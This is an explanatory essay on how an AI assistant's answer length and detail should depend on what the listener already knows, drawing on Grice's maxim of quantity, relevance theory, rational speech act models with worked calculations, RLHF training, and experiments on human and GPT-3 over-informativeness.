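# How much an AI assistant should say, given what the listener already knows

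## The right amount of information, and why it depends on the listener

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions from people who differ widely in what they already know. A paragraph that suits a student can waste an expert's time, and the student may learn nothing from one written for the expert. Pragmatics, the study of language in use, covers how speakers fit what they say to their listeners. The subject is decades older than language models, and researchers now apply its terms and some of its tests to AI.

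In the programming language Python, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Suppose two people ask an assistant why, in exactly the same words. One started programming last week and suspects that something is broken. The other is a specialist with the question that the programmer Julia Evans worked through in *Why does 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30000000000000004?* (2023). Evans already knew that computers cannot store 0.1 exactly, but wanted to know why the result wasn't a number closer to 0.3, since the computer can store one.

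An answer for the beginner, based on the Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, might run:

> Your computer stores numbers in binary, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. Python stores the closest number it can, so tiny errors show up in sums. This isn't a bug. You can round the result before you display it and use math.isclose to test for equality.

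The specialist's answer follows Evans's arithmetic. (A float is a number in the binary format that most machines use for decimals, and its significand is the part that holds the digits.)

> The exact sum of the two stored values is halfway between two neighbouring 64-bit floats, which Python prints as 0.3 and 0.30000000000000004. The usual rule rounds a tie to the float with an even significand, which here is the larger one.

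Each answer gives its reader what they need in 52 words. If the answers were swapped, the specialist would read five things they already know: binary storage, the nearest number, the absence of a bug, rounding and math.isclose. They would still not learn why the sum missed 0.3. The beginner would read about a tie between two floats without learning why adding two short decimals needs rounding at all, that the program is fine, or what to do about the odd digits.

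### Grice's maxim and common ground

The standard account of how much to say comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) treats talk as a joint activity. According to his cooperative principle, each participant should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at each stage. The principle covers more specific maxims of quantity, quality (truth), relation (relevance) and manner (how one puts things).

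Grice's maxim of quantity has two parts. A contribution should be "as informative as is required (for the current purposes of the exchange)", and it should not be "more informative than is required", though Grice thought the second part was open to dispute. He compares this to mending a car. If you need four screws, you expect your helper to hand you four, rather than two or six.

The words in brackets matter because they make the right amount depend on what the listener is trying to do, as well as on what the listener knows. A specialist writing an invoicing program, who only wants the totals to come out right, doesn't need the rule about ties. The Python documentation points such a reader to the decimal module, which does arithmetic suitable for accounts.

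An answer is informative to the extent that it tells this listener things they need for their purpose and don't already know. It is under-informative if it leaves out something the listener needs and doesn't know, and over-informative if it includes something they already know or don't need. An answer can be both at once. The beginner's answer gave the specialist five superfluous facts and omitted the two that mattered, so neither trimming it nor adding more of the same would have helped.

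Some answers are bad for any listener. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), a test for language models that learn from relatively little text, pairs good answers with bad ones. When Leslie asks Thomas what he had for supper, the good answer is tomato soup and the bad one is "A dish". When Joan asks for his favourite fruit, the good answer is watermelon "which is juicy" and the bad one is watermelon "which is a fruit". Anyone who can ask that question knows that a watermelon is a fruit, so a researcher can mark the answer wrong without knowing who asked. A researcher can't mark the floating-point answers this way without knowing who is reading.

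Common ground makes the watermelon case easy. The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines it as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. People can have the same information without it being common ground, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows. Betty emails Fred to say that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know, but neither knows that the other does. If she had emailed them together, her visit would have been common ground. A speaker can safely leave out only what both sides know they share.

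Clark describes two sources of common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group. Once two people learn that they are both paediatricians, each can assume the other knows how paediatrics is practised. Personal common ground comes from shared experience, above all conversation. Clark argues that chatbots have little of either because they have no biography or profession, and that a nuclear physicist talking to one will therefore wonder whether to bring up leptons and the flavours of quarks. Current models can handle the physics, but a more lasting problem is that the chatbot may have no evidence that its user is a physicist.

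### Length, difficulty and informativeness

Studies often measure one property of an AI answer and draw conclusions about another. They should separately measure the number of words, the difficulty of the wording and the number of facts new to the listener.

Counting words is easy. For difficulty, researchers commonly turn to readability formulas, and *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) combines two of them. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

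grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Dale–Chall score uses the share of words outside a list familiar to fourth-grade pupils. Both formulas use only the text, so neither accounts for what the reader knows about the subject.

The floating-point example shows how each quantity can move while the others stay put:

- **Length.** Print the beginner's answer twice. The count goes from 52 words to 104, both ratios in the formula stay the same, so the grade does too, and the second copy adds no facts.
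- **Difficulty.** "In binary, a computer can only get close to one tenth" and "Computers' finite binary representations of one tenth are necessarily only approximations" state the same fact in eleven words each. The formula puts them at grade 5.9 and grade 19.8.
- **Informativeness.** Give the beginner's answer, unaltered, to the specialist. The words and the grade are the same as before, and the number of new facts falls from five to none.

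This makes informativeness hard to study, because measuring the text alone cannot detect the change. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, runs into this problem. Every model wrote longer and more correct answers to open questions (308 words on average) than to semi-open ones (91 words). The scoring compares the claims in each answer with those in a legal expert's reference answer, so stronger models get credit for the extra correct content they include when they write more. The study therefore lists length as a confounder.

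On a Spanish readability scale where higher means easier, the models' answers averaged 40.3 and the experts' averaged 45.2. The gap was widest on simple questions, where the experts wrote plainly (52.5) and the models' answers were still fuller and more technical (42.8). These measures describe the answers well, but they don't show how much a particular reader would learn, and a tenant and a judge would learn very different amounts from the same answer.

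Other measures come closer than a word count to showing whether a reply says the right amount. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) records "idea density", the number of distinct ideas relative to the length of a message, separately from sentence length and readability, but a paragraph gets the same score whoever reads it. *Not What, But How* (2026) has a language model judge whether a reply to a post provides adequate information without needless detail or omission, which turns Grice's maxim into a yes-or-no label. However, a "no" could mean that the reply contained too much or too little, and the judge has to guess what the post's writer knew from little more than the post itself.

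When experimenters control what each participant knows, they can calculate exactly how much a speaker should say. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) use a game in which three directors each see one side of a hidden Lego structure and instruct a builder. A fully usable instruction must be true to the director's view, contain something not yet on the board, and score 1 on a ratio. The ratio is the number of facts in the instruction that match the director's view, divided by the number of facts that are in the instruction, in that view but still missing from the board, or both.

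Suppose a director sees four blocks and one is already in place. Naming the three missing blocks scores 3/3, and naming only two of them scores 2/3. But naming all four scores 4/4, even though the builder can already see one of them. Padding lowers the ratio, as VanderHoeven and colleagues describe, when it goes beyond what the director sees, but not when it accurately repeats what everyone knows. The ratio is therefore a good test for instructions that say too little and a weak one for instructions that say too much.

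### How an assistant learns to answer, and what it has to go on

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web. The result can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, which has to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush and then runs on through the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. (Even the dates are arguably more than the question required.)

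The further training usually starts with examples of questions and good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI version that later work followed. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much the raters would like an answer to a given question, expressed as a single number. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the assistant so that its answers scored higher. Lambert notes that RLHF is now one of several stages, which include training on problems whose answers a program can check.

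Using a single score for each answer matters when listeners differ. In the usual design, called Bradley–Terry, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Suppose raters compared the two floating-point answers and seven in ten preferred the beginner's. Training would score that answer about 0.85 higher, and reinforcement learning would then push the assistant towards it for everyone who typed the question. Perhaps the other three in ten disagreed because they knew more about floats, but the score can't record that, and their votes only make the gap smaller.

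The people who rank the answers are also, as a rule, not the people who asked. Most of the prompts in the OpenAI work came from customers, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. (Average raters also tend to like longer answers, which is a separate pull.)

An assistant can still adapt when it has evidence of what the listener knows. The wording of the question may be enough. Someone who asks "I know 0.1 isn't exact, but why not the nearer float?" is clearly a specialist. Earlier turns of the conversation add evidence, and the assistant can also ask. People often check what a listener knows. In Clark's example, a visitor to London checks that a stranger is local before asking the way to the British Museum.

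Some assistants also keep a stored memory of past conversations. If the user has forgotten something stored there, the assistant has that information, but it is not common ground. The company that deploys an assistant can also use system instructions, placed before the conversation, to tell it that its users are nurses, for example. Such instructions describe a class of people, so the assistant is writing for imagined readers, roughly as a newspaper reporter does.

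### What different studies can measure

In controlled experiments, researchers set what the listener knows, so they can count missing and superfluous facts, but the tasks are artificial. Related experiments test whether a model that isn't told what a person knows can infer it from what they write. In persona audits, researchers ask a model the same question several times, changing only how the user describes themselves, and compare the answers. This can show exactly what changes, but no real novices or experts take part.

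Reader studies test explanations on real people. *ELI-Why* (2025) shows why this is necessary. The explanations that models wrote for more educated audiences had longer sentences, longer reading times and harder readability scores, but those measures can't establish whether such readers learned anything new. Conversation logs record real users with real purposes, though analysts have to estimate each user's expertise from the transcript. Length benchmarks measure how far an answer exceeds the shortest one that would suffice, usually without specifying a listener. Studies of preference data and reward models examine the training signal, and can show which answers it favours before any user has asked a question.

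## Theory: from Grice's maxim to a formula for how much to say

Few people dispute the first half of the maxim of quantity, but Grice had doubts about the second half, the rule against saying too much. He considered the objection that an over-informative speaker is still cooperating and merely wastes time. He gave two possible replies. Extra information can confuse people by raising side issues, and it can mislead them because they may think the speaker had a particular reason for including it. But he still suspected that the rule was unnecessary, since the maxim of relation ("Be relevant") would already exclude the extra material.

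That suspicion is right about digressions, but it doesn't cover the floating-point specialist. "Computers store numbers in binary" is relevant to why 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't equal 0.3, and the specialist has no use for the sentence only because they already know it. So either the second half of the maxim has to stay, or "relevant" has to depend on what the particular listener knows, and later writers tried both.

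### Two principles, one trade-off and a weaker rule

The linguist Laurence Horn kept Grice's limit on how much to say and paired it with an opposing principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* explains, Horn's Q principle is to say as much as you can, and his R principle is to say no more than you must. Each holds only as far as the other allows. If someone tells you "He entered a house", the Q principle leads you to infer that it wasn't his own, because the speaker could easily have said "his house". If someone tells you "He broke a finger", the R principle leads you to infer that it was his own, because the speaker could leave out the obvious part.

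"A house" and "a finger" have the same form, and critics, including the philosophers Ernie Lepore, Matthew Stone and Wayne Davis, point out that Horn's two principles don't predict which inference goes with which sentence. Ranking the principles doesn't help, because putting Q first makes the inference about the finger hard to explain, and putting R first does the same for the house. Someone deciding how much to say has the same difficulty, since Q is a reason to add a sentence, R is a reason to cut it, and Horn doesn't say how to weigh one against the other.

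Relevance theory took the other route and made relevance depend on the listener. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, define it by two quantities. A remark is more relevant to a person the more worthwhile conclusions they can draw by combining it with what they already believe, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. In their example, Mary dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and phones her host to ask what is for dinner. The host could truthfully say "meat", "chicken", or "either we are serving chicken or (72 – 26) is not 46". "Chicken" beats "meat" because Mary can conclude more from it. It also beats the third answer, which leads to the same conclusions with more work. (If Mary had already seen the menu, "chicken" would do almost nothing for her.)

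This is close to what an assistant needs, but in each of the example's comparisons either the effect or the effort stays the same, while a longer explanation usually increases both. Wilson and Sperber accept that their notion only allows comparisons in some cases, and argue that people judge relevance intuitively rather than by calculating. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that nobody has a unit for mental effort, and that any remark has infinitely many implications to count. They also give a good counterexample, in which two people are walking in torrential rain and one says that it is raining really hard. The remark tells the other nothing new, so under the theory it has no relevance, yet people talk like this all the time.

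Programmers who wrote text-generating software faced the maxim as a practical problem. In *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter look at programs that must describe an object so that a reader can pick it out. Taken literally, the maxim requires the fewest properties that together distinguish the object from everything else nearby. Dale's early program added whichever property ruled out the most remaining objects, and stopped when only the right one was left.

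The program doesn't always find the shortest description. Suppose a tray holds the pen you want and six others. "Blue" rules out pens 1, 2, 4 and 5, "long" rules out 1, 2 and 3, and "new" rules out 4, 5 and 6. The program starts with "blue", which rules out the most pens, but then needs both other words. It produces "the long new blue pen" when "the long new pen" would have been enough. Reiter showed that finding the shortest description is NP-hard in general, so the work can grow extremely fast as the number of properties increases. Experiments also suggested that people don't produce minimal descriptions.

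Dale and Reiter therefore settle for a weaker rule, that speakers shouldn't go out of their way to add unneeded information. A program that works through a list of goals follows this rule automatically, because it includes only information that serves a goal. Some words that seem unnecessary do serve one. In "Sit by the newly-painted table", "newly-painted" doesn't help the listener find the table, but it warns them not to touch it.

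The weaker rule seems right for descriptions. For a chatbot's explanation, the difficulty becomes choosing the goal. If the goal is "explain the rounding error", every sentence of the beginner's answer serves it, whoever is reading. The goal has to be something like "tell this person what they don't know about the rounding error", so the program still has to estimate what the person knows.

### What listeners conclude from an omission

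A speaker can't avoid the problem by saying less, because listeners also draw conclusions from what is left out. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all do, since a speaker who knew that they all did would have said so. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if someone has just asked whether all athletes smoke, the same words can convey that the speaker doesn't know. In Wilson and Sperber's example, a writer announces "I have already written a third of the paper", and the audience may conclude that two thirds are still to come. If someone doesn't answer a question at all, people conclude that they can't or don't want to.

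A listener can take a gap in an answer to mean that the missing thing is false, that it doesn't matter here, or that the speaker assumed they knew it. Suppose an assistant lists what to avoid while taking a certain medicine and leaves out alcohol. A pharmacist, who didn't need the list, knows that alcohol is dangerous with this drug and will assume the assistant left it out because it was obvious, but a patient who doesn't know may conclude that a drink is fine.

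Mentioning something unprompted can also change how listeners interpret it. In an experiment in *This Better Be Interesting*, people read reports of what a speaker had said and chose between a lower, more typical value and a higher, less typical one. They leaned towards the typical value when the speaker had been answering a question, but split about evenly when the remark was unprompted. People seem to expect unprompted remarks to be newsworthy. If so, an assistant that volunteers a very rare side effect may make it sound less rare than it is.

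Listeners may also wonder what the speaker thinks of them. One reason a speaker can seem to say too much or too little, according to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, is that they may expect the listener to have different knowledge. A specialist who reads "This isn't a bug" learns nothing about floats, but can reasonably conclude that the assistant took them for a beginner.

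### The speaker as a formula

The rational speech act (RSA) model quantifies the trade-off that Horn and relevance theory left open. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) builds the model up from a very simple listener. In its example, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. The speaker wants the listener to pick one of them and may say only one word.

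The model starts with a literal listener, who takes words at face value and shares belief equally among the objects that fit. On hearing "blue", this listener gives the blue square and the blue circle 50% each. On hearing "circle", they are certain. (If some objects were likelier than others beforehand, the listener would weight them accordingly.)

The speaker then scores each word by how well it would work on that listener, less what it costs to say:

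utility = log P(listener reaches the intended meaning | utterance) − cost

The logarithm is the natural one. It is zero when the listener is sure to get the meaning and falls without limit as the chance approaches zero, so no saving in cost can rescue a word that can't convey the meaning at all. The speaker doesn't always pick the highest score, but picks it more often than the others:

P(speaker chooses the utterance) ∝ exp(α × utility)

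The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the probability of each option is its right-hand side divided by the total for all the options. The number α sets how strictly the speaker favours the option with the highest value. Because the exponential undoes the logarithm, the right-hand side equals the chance of success raised to the power α, times e^(−α × cost).

Suppose the speaker means the blue circle, both words take equal effort to say, and α is 1. "Circle" succeeds with probability 1 and "blue" with probability 0.5, so the speaker says "circle" two times in three. With α at 4, the odds rise from 2:1 to 16:1, and the speaker says "circle" 94% of the time.

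Scontras and colleagues match the parts of the formula to Grice's maxims. Quality is covered because a false word has no chance of success, and quantity because a word that fits fewer objects has a better chance. The cost term covers the part of manner that concerns economy. The second half of the quantity maxim doesn't need its own term, because the cost term already penalizes extra words, and nothing offsets that penalty unless the words bring the listener closer to the meaning. So Grice may have been right that the rule is superfluous, though in this model it is cost that makes it so, where Grice had pointed to relevance.

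A more sophisticated listener also learns from what the speaker left out. On hearing "blue", this listener considers what a speaker would have said for each object. A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" half the time and "square" the other half. A speaker who meant the blue circle would say "blue" only a third of the time, because "circle" was a better choice. So the listener puts 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.33), or 60%, on the blue square. "Blue" fits both objects equally well, so the probability rises from 50% to 60% only because the speaker didn't say "circle".

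What happens if the listener already knows what the speaker has to say? Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, use a version of the model in which this is easy to see. Their main interest is elsewhere: they prove that if people write like RSA speakers, a perfect language model of their text contains enough to work out which sentences follow from which. For that they need to measure information by the change in the listener's beliefs:

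information gained = log P(meaning | utterance) − log P(meaning before the utterance)

This subtracts the same amount from every option for any one listener, so the speaker's choices stay the same. But if the listener was already certain, both probabilities are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the gain is 0. The utterance still has its cost, so its net utility is negative and silence would have been better.

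Suppose the sentence "Computers store numbers in binary" has a cost of 0.3. It tells the specialist nothing new, so its utility is −0.3, while the utility of leaving it out is 0. The speaker would say it 35% of the time with α at 2, and about 5% of the time with α at 10. An RSA speaker is therefore biased towards economy but not perfectly economical. Merrill and colleagues also assume that listeners fully absorb everything they have already heard. Real readers skim, forget and misunderstand, so repetition can help them.

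### One question from an expert and a novice

An assistant can use the same formula to choose between whole answers. Suppose, with made-up numbers and α set to 2, that it has a short answer full of jargon, with a cost of 0.2, and a long one in plain words, with a cost of 1.0. An expert would understand the short answer with probability 0.90 and the long one with probability 0.95. For a novice, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90.

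| Listener and answer | Chance of understanding | Log of the chance | Cost | Utility | How often the speaker chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, short | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.2 | −0.31 | 82% |
| Expert, long | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1.0 | −1.05 | 18% |
| Novice, short | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.2 | −2.50 | 6% |
| Novice, long | 0.90 | −0.11 | 1.0 | −1.11 | 94% |

For the expert, the short answer scores 0.75 higher than the long one. Multiplying by α gives 1.49, and e^1.49 is about 4.4, so the speaker chooses the short answer at odds of 4.4 to 1. The long answer would raise the expert's chance of understanding by only five percentage points, too little to outweigh its extra 0.8 in cost. It would raise the novice's chance by 80 points, which easily outweighs that cost.

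The assistant usually doesn't know who is asking, so it can weight the utilities by how likely each kind of reader is. Giving an expert the long answer lowers utility by 0.75, and giving a novice the short one lowers it by 1.40, nearly twice as much. If p is the probability that the reader is an expert, the short answer is better only if p × 0.75 is greater than (1 − p) × 1.40, which means p is above 65%. At even odds, the assistant should therefore write the long answer.

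Writing at length for a stranger can therefore be sensible, but it would be a mistake for an assistant to keep writing at that length after the stranger has turned out to be an expert. Clark and another psychologist, Ellen Isaacs, paired people who knew New York with people who didn't, and found that people pick up on such evidence of expertise.

The 65% threshold depends on how the speaker averages over listeners. It comes from averaging the two utilities, where the logarithm makes a lost novice count very heavily. If the speaker instead averages the chances of being understood and then takes the logarithm, the threshold drops to 39%. Neither method is wrong, but they differ in how heavily they penalize leaving some readers completely lost to save the others time. The theory doesn't determine how large that penalty should be.

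Now change one thing. Suppose the speaker has acquired a taste for length, as a model might in training, so that the long answer earns a bonus of 0.8 where it used to carry an extra cost of 0.8. The expert now gets the long answer 85% of the time, up from 18%. The novice gets it more than 99% of the time, up from 94%. Nearly all of the change falls on the expert, because the novice was getting the long answer anyway. (Simply making length free would bring the expert's figure to 53%.)

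The speaker's estimate of what each reader understands is the same in both versions, so an assistant can judge a reader's knowledge well and still explain too much to an expert. The bonus also makes the assistant's ability to adapt harder to see in its answers. Without the bonus, the novice is 76 percentage points more likely than the expert to get the long answer, but with it the difference is only about 15 points.

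### What people and GPT-3 add to a "no"

Researchers have tested ideas like these on yes-or-no questions, where anything beyond a one-word answer is extra. Even here, the asker's purpose affects how much people say. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* describes an old experiment by Clark in which callers asked liquor stores whether a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5. Staff were more likely to give the actual price if the caller had first said they wanted to buy some bourbon, and more likely to answer with a plain yes or no if the caller had said they had $5 to spend.

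Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, put people in the position of the staff. In one scenario, a bartender has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A bare "no" would be a true and complete answer. In the first experiment, 162 people recruited online each typed answers to four such questions, drawn from 30 short scenarios. The analysis excluded four people who failed an attention check.

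Most people said more than that, but selectively. The most common reply offered only the best substitute, the iced coffee in this example. For every 100 such replies, the fitted statistical model implies about 35 that included the soda or its equivalent, 22 that offered nothing, 19 that listed everything in stock, and fewer than one that offered only the wine.

But iced coffee is also the drink most like iced tea, so participants might have been matching similar things without thinking about the customer. The second experiment addressed this with 12 scenarios, each in two versions that had the same question and alternatives but a different purpose for the asker. In an invented example, someone who asks for a candle in a power cut could use a torch, while someone who asks for one while laying a dinner table might prefer flowers. Each of the 130 recruits saw only one version of any scenario,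 and the analysis included 119 of them. Participants offered different things depending on the asker's purpose.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then gave the same scenarios to language models, including a 2022 version of GPT-3. They helped the models slightly by always listing the best substitute first. GPT-3 answered under four conditions: with no example, with a worked explanation of why one option would suit an asker best, with a sample question and answer, and with both the explanation and the answer. These are the results of the second experiment, as percentages of replies. "Other sensible options" includes replies that combined suitable alternatives.

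| Who answered | Best substitute only | Other sensible options | Item most like the request | Everything | Unrelated item | Bare "no" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 33 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-3, no example | 6 | 31 | 9 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-3, explanation only | 28 | 21 | 4 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-3, sample answer | 54 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-3, explanation and answer | 45 | 22 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

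With no example or explanation, GPT-3 listed everything 42% of the time, against 3% for people. Explaining the reasoning without giving an example raised the share of replies with only the best substitute from 6% to 28%, so the model could use information about the asker's purpose. But it still listed everything 39% of the time. Finding the relevant item and leaving out the others seem to be different skills, and GPT-3 learned to leave items out from seeing one short answer. Even then, it offered an unrelated item in 8% of replies, which people almost never did.

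Typing effort may explain part of the gap. Participants couldn't paste text from the scenario, so each extra drink they mentioned took a little more effort, which wasn't true for GPT-3. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that a penalty on length might bring the models closer to people. In RSA, this penalty would correspond to the cost term, which the models lacked.

GPT-3 is long out of date, so we can't infer from the 42% how current assistants behave. The absence of a bare "no" doesn't generalize to all language models either, since an earlier version of GPT-3 gave up to half its replies in that form. The design is more useful now than the numbers, because it can distinguish a model that misjudges what is relevant from one that knows what is relevant but lists everything anyway.

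A later paper, Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, turns the barman's reasoning into an RSA model. ("Polar" is the linguist's word for yes-or-no.) The barman first works out what the customer probably wants, on the principle that people who want iced tea are the likeliest to ask for it. He then scores each possible answer. Linglib, a library of linguistic models written as code, records the formula, which in words is:

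utility = (1 − β) × log P(customer has the right picture of what is in stock | answer) + β × value of the answer to the customer − w × number of drinks named

The weight β sets how much the barman cares about helping the customer choose, as opposed to informing them about the stock in general. The values come from people's ratings, which for someone who wanted iced tea were about 57 out of 100 for iced coffee, 36 for soda and 24 for Chardonnay.

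Linglib also includes a worked example of a simplified version, with β and w both set to 0.96. On a ten-point scale, and allowing for some doubt about what the customer wants, a bare "no" is worth 3.4, mentioning the iced coffee 5.6 and listing everything 7.1. These scores ignore length. With a penalty for each drink named, the full list of three drops to about 4.0, below the 4.3 for the iced coffee alone. If the penalty per drink falls from 0.96 to below about 0.78, the full list scores highest. A fairly small change in the penalty is therefore enough to switch the preferred answer from the iced coffee alone to the full list, which is a move in the direction of GPT-3's replies.

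The full model predicts iced coffee alone in 62% of replies, a bare "no" in 22%, soda in 14%, and the wine or the full list in less than 1% each. It gets the order of people's preferences about right. However, researchers chose the weights to fit the data, and they don't carry over between studies. The best-fitting β was 0.96 in the iced-tea scenarios, which put almost all the weight on the customer's needs, but only 0.29 in the scenarios with two purposes. Both tasks involve suggesting a substitute for something unavailable, and it isn't obvious why people should care so much less about being useful in the second. Since the formula needs new weights even for such a similar task, it is a good description of what people did, but an assistant can't yet use it to decide in advance how much to say.

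### Why people say more than they need to

The best-known evidence that speakers aren't strictly economical is that they over-describe things, such as by asking for "the red pen" when there is only one pen. *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences* reports that such over-specification is ubiquitous. It also cites a communication game in which listeners objected to descriptions that fitted two objects but drew no further conclusions from descriptions with unnecessary detail. The researchers who ran the game concluded that people are "only moderately Gricean".

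This is hard to explain with the simplest RSA speaker model. If a table holds a small red cup, a large red cup and a large green cup, "the small cup" already identifies the small one with certainty. Adding "red" gives the listener no more information and incurs a penalty for the extra word, so the speaker should usually leave it out, however small the penalty.

Degen and colleagues (2020) replied that redundancy helps when words are unreliable cues. In the simple model, "small" is either true or false of each cup, but people disagree about what is small, and they can misjudge sizes from where they are sitting. Scontras and colleagues note that the formula works just as well if a word fits an object to some degree. As an illustration, suppose "small" fits the small cup to degree 0.8 and each large one to degree 0.2, while "red" fits red cups to degree 0.95 and the green one to degree 0.05.

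On hearing "small", the listener now picks the right cup with probability 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 67%. For "small red", multiplying the degrees to which the two words fit each cup gives 0.76, 0.19 and 0.01, so the probability rises to 79%. Its natural logarithm rises by 0.17, so a speaker should add "red" whenever the penalty for the extra word is less than 0.17.

Redundant size words help less than redundant colour words. If a small green cup replaces the large red one, "red" is enough to identify the small red cup. Saying "small red" instead raises the listener's accuracy only from 90% to 94%. This account therefore predicts that people will add needless colours much more readily than needless sizes.

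Whether a word is a reliable cue also depends on the listener. A specialist knows exactly what "significand" refers to, but a beginner may guess at its meaning or skip it. Adding "the part that holds the digits" helps the beginner in the same way that "red" helps a listener identify the cup, while the specialist doesn't need it. The argument therefore supports explaining a term to someone who may not know it, but not explaining every term to everyone.

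### What the formula leaves open

In all of these examples, somebody has listed the possible meanings and answers in advance, such as three cups or four drinks. Nobody can make such a list for "Why does 0.1 + 0.2 come out wrong?" because an assistant could write any number of different paragraphs in reply. RSA can only rank replies that something else has generated.

"The listener reaches the intended meaning" is also too coarse for an explanation, because a reader may grasp why the error occurs but miss how to deal with it. You could treat the answer as a set of separate facts, each with its own probability, but then you have to decide how much each fact matters to this reader. Researchers in the iced-tea study could ask people to rate four drinks, but no comparable ratings exist for the sentences of an explanation, and they would change with the reader's purpose. The specialist who is only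 writing an invoicing program would rate the rule about ties near zero.

The cost term in the theory can represent either the speaker's effort or the reader's. In the laboratory games it is mostly the speaker's. But an assistant can write an extra paragraph with almost no effort, while the reader has to spend time on it. Merrill and colleagues, for instance, accept any measure of complexity that adds up across sentences, and length is only one candidate. If the cost term represents the reader's effort, it should differ between readers, and the worked example was wrong to use the same value for the expert and the novice. A curious student may enjoy three paragraphs of background that would annoy an engineer who is trying to fix something.

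The hardest part of applying the theory is estimating the probabilities. In the worked example, a novice's chance of understanding the short answer was given as one in ten. A real assistant has to estimate that figure from a few lines of text, and an outside observer can't see the estimate. This makes it hard to use the theory to explain what assistants do. Suppose experts get the long answer 85% of the time. A length bonus of 0.8 would produce that figure, as shown above, but so would the original costs with no bonus, if the speaker wrongly believed that experts understand the short answer only 18% of the time.

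One of the two speakers has to stop valuing length for its own sake, and the other has to form a better idea of its reader. You can't tell from the answers alone which speaker you have. An experimenter can start to separate them by telling the speaker explicitly what the listener knows and checking whether the answer changes.

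## Controlled experiments: speakers, and language models, told who is listening

Psychologists ran experiments of this kind on people long before they could run them on chatbots. In one that Clark describes, a Harvard student named Kingsbury stopped pedestrians in Boston and asked the way to Jordan Marsh, a nearby department store. If he asked in a local accent, people gave him brief directions, enough for someone from the area. If he added "I'm from out of town", they mentioned more landmarks and explained how to recognize the store. They gave just as much detail when he put on a rural Missouri accent.

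### Postcards and paper shapes

In a 1987 experiment by Clark and Isaacs, one person, the director, had to tell another, the matcher, how to put sixteen postcards of New York landmarks in a particular order. In each of the 32 pairs, both people, only one, or neither might be New Yorkers, and they didn't know beforehand whether their partner was one. A director could simply say "Citicorp Building" when both were New Yorkers, but might describe the same card as the building with the slanted roof to a matcher who didn't know the city. Descriptions for these matchers were generally longer.

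The name is short, but a partner who doesn't know it needs the description, which works for anyone who has the picture. Partners soon discovered which they needed. One director described the tenth card as "just one huge building pointed at the top, Citicorp Center", and the matcher asked whether the director was looking at it from the base. Each now had a good idea of what the other knew, because the director had used the name and the matcher had asked about the photograph. After two postcards, people could tell New Yorkers from everyone else 85% of the time.

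What partners know also changes as they talk. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) studied this with shapes that nobody had a name for. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part. Partners sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 tangrams, geometric figures that look vaguely like people. One partner, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the figures in the right order. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

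One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating", with two arms out in front. By the fourth round, the description was just "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Only about 2% of figures ended up in the wrong place, so the short descriptions worked. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, report a pair whose description of a figure shrank from 54 words to four.

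There is a duller explanation for some of this. Within a round, each figure that the matcher places leaves fewer to confuse with the next, and the last one hardly needs describing. In the first round, descriptions did get shorter by 4.6 words from each position to the next. By the sixth round, however, they shortened by only 0.4 words per position, although the choice was narrowing exactly as before. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the pairs had by then agreed on names that worked whatever else was on the table. (With descriptions down to about eight words, there was also less left to cut.)

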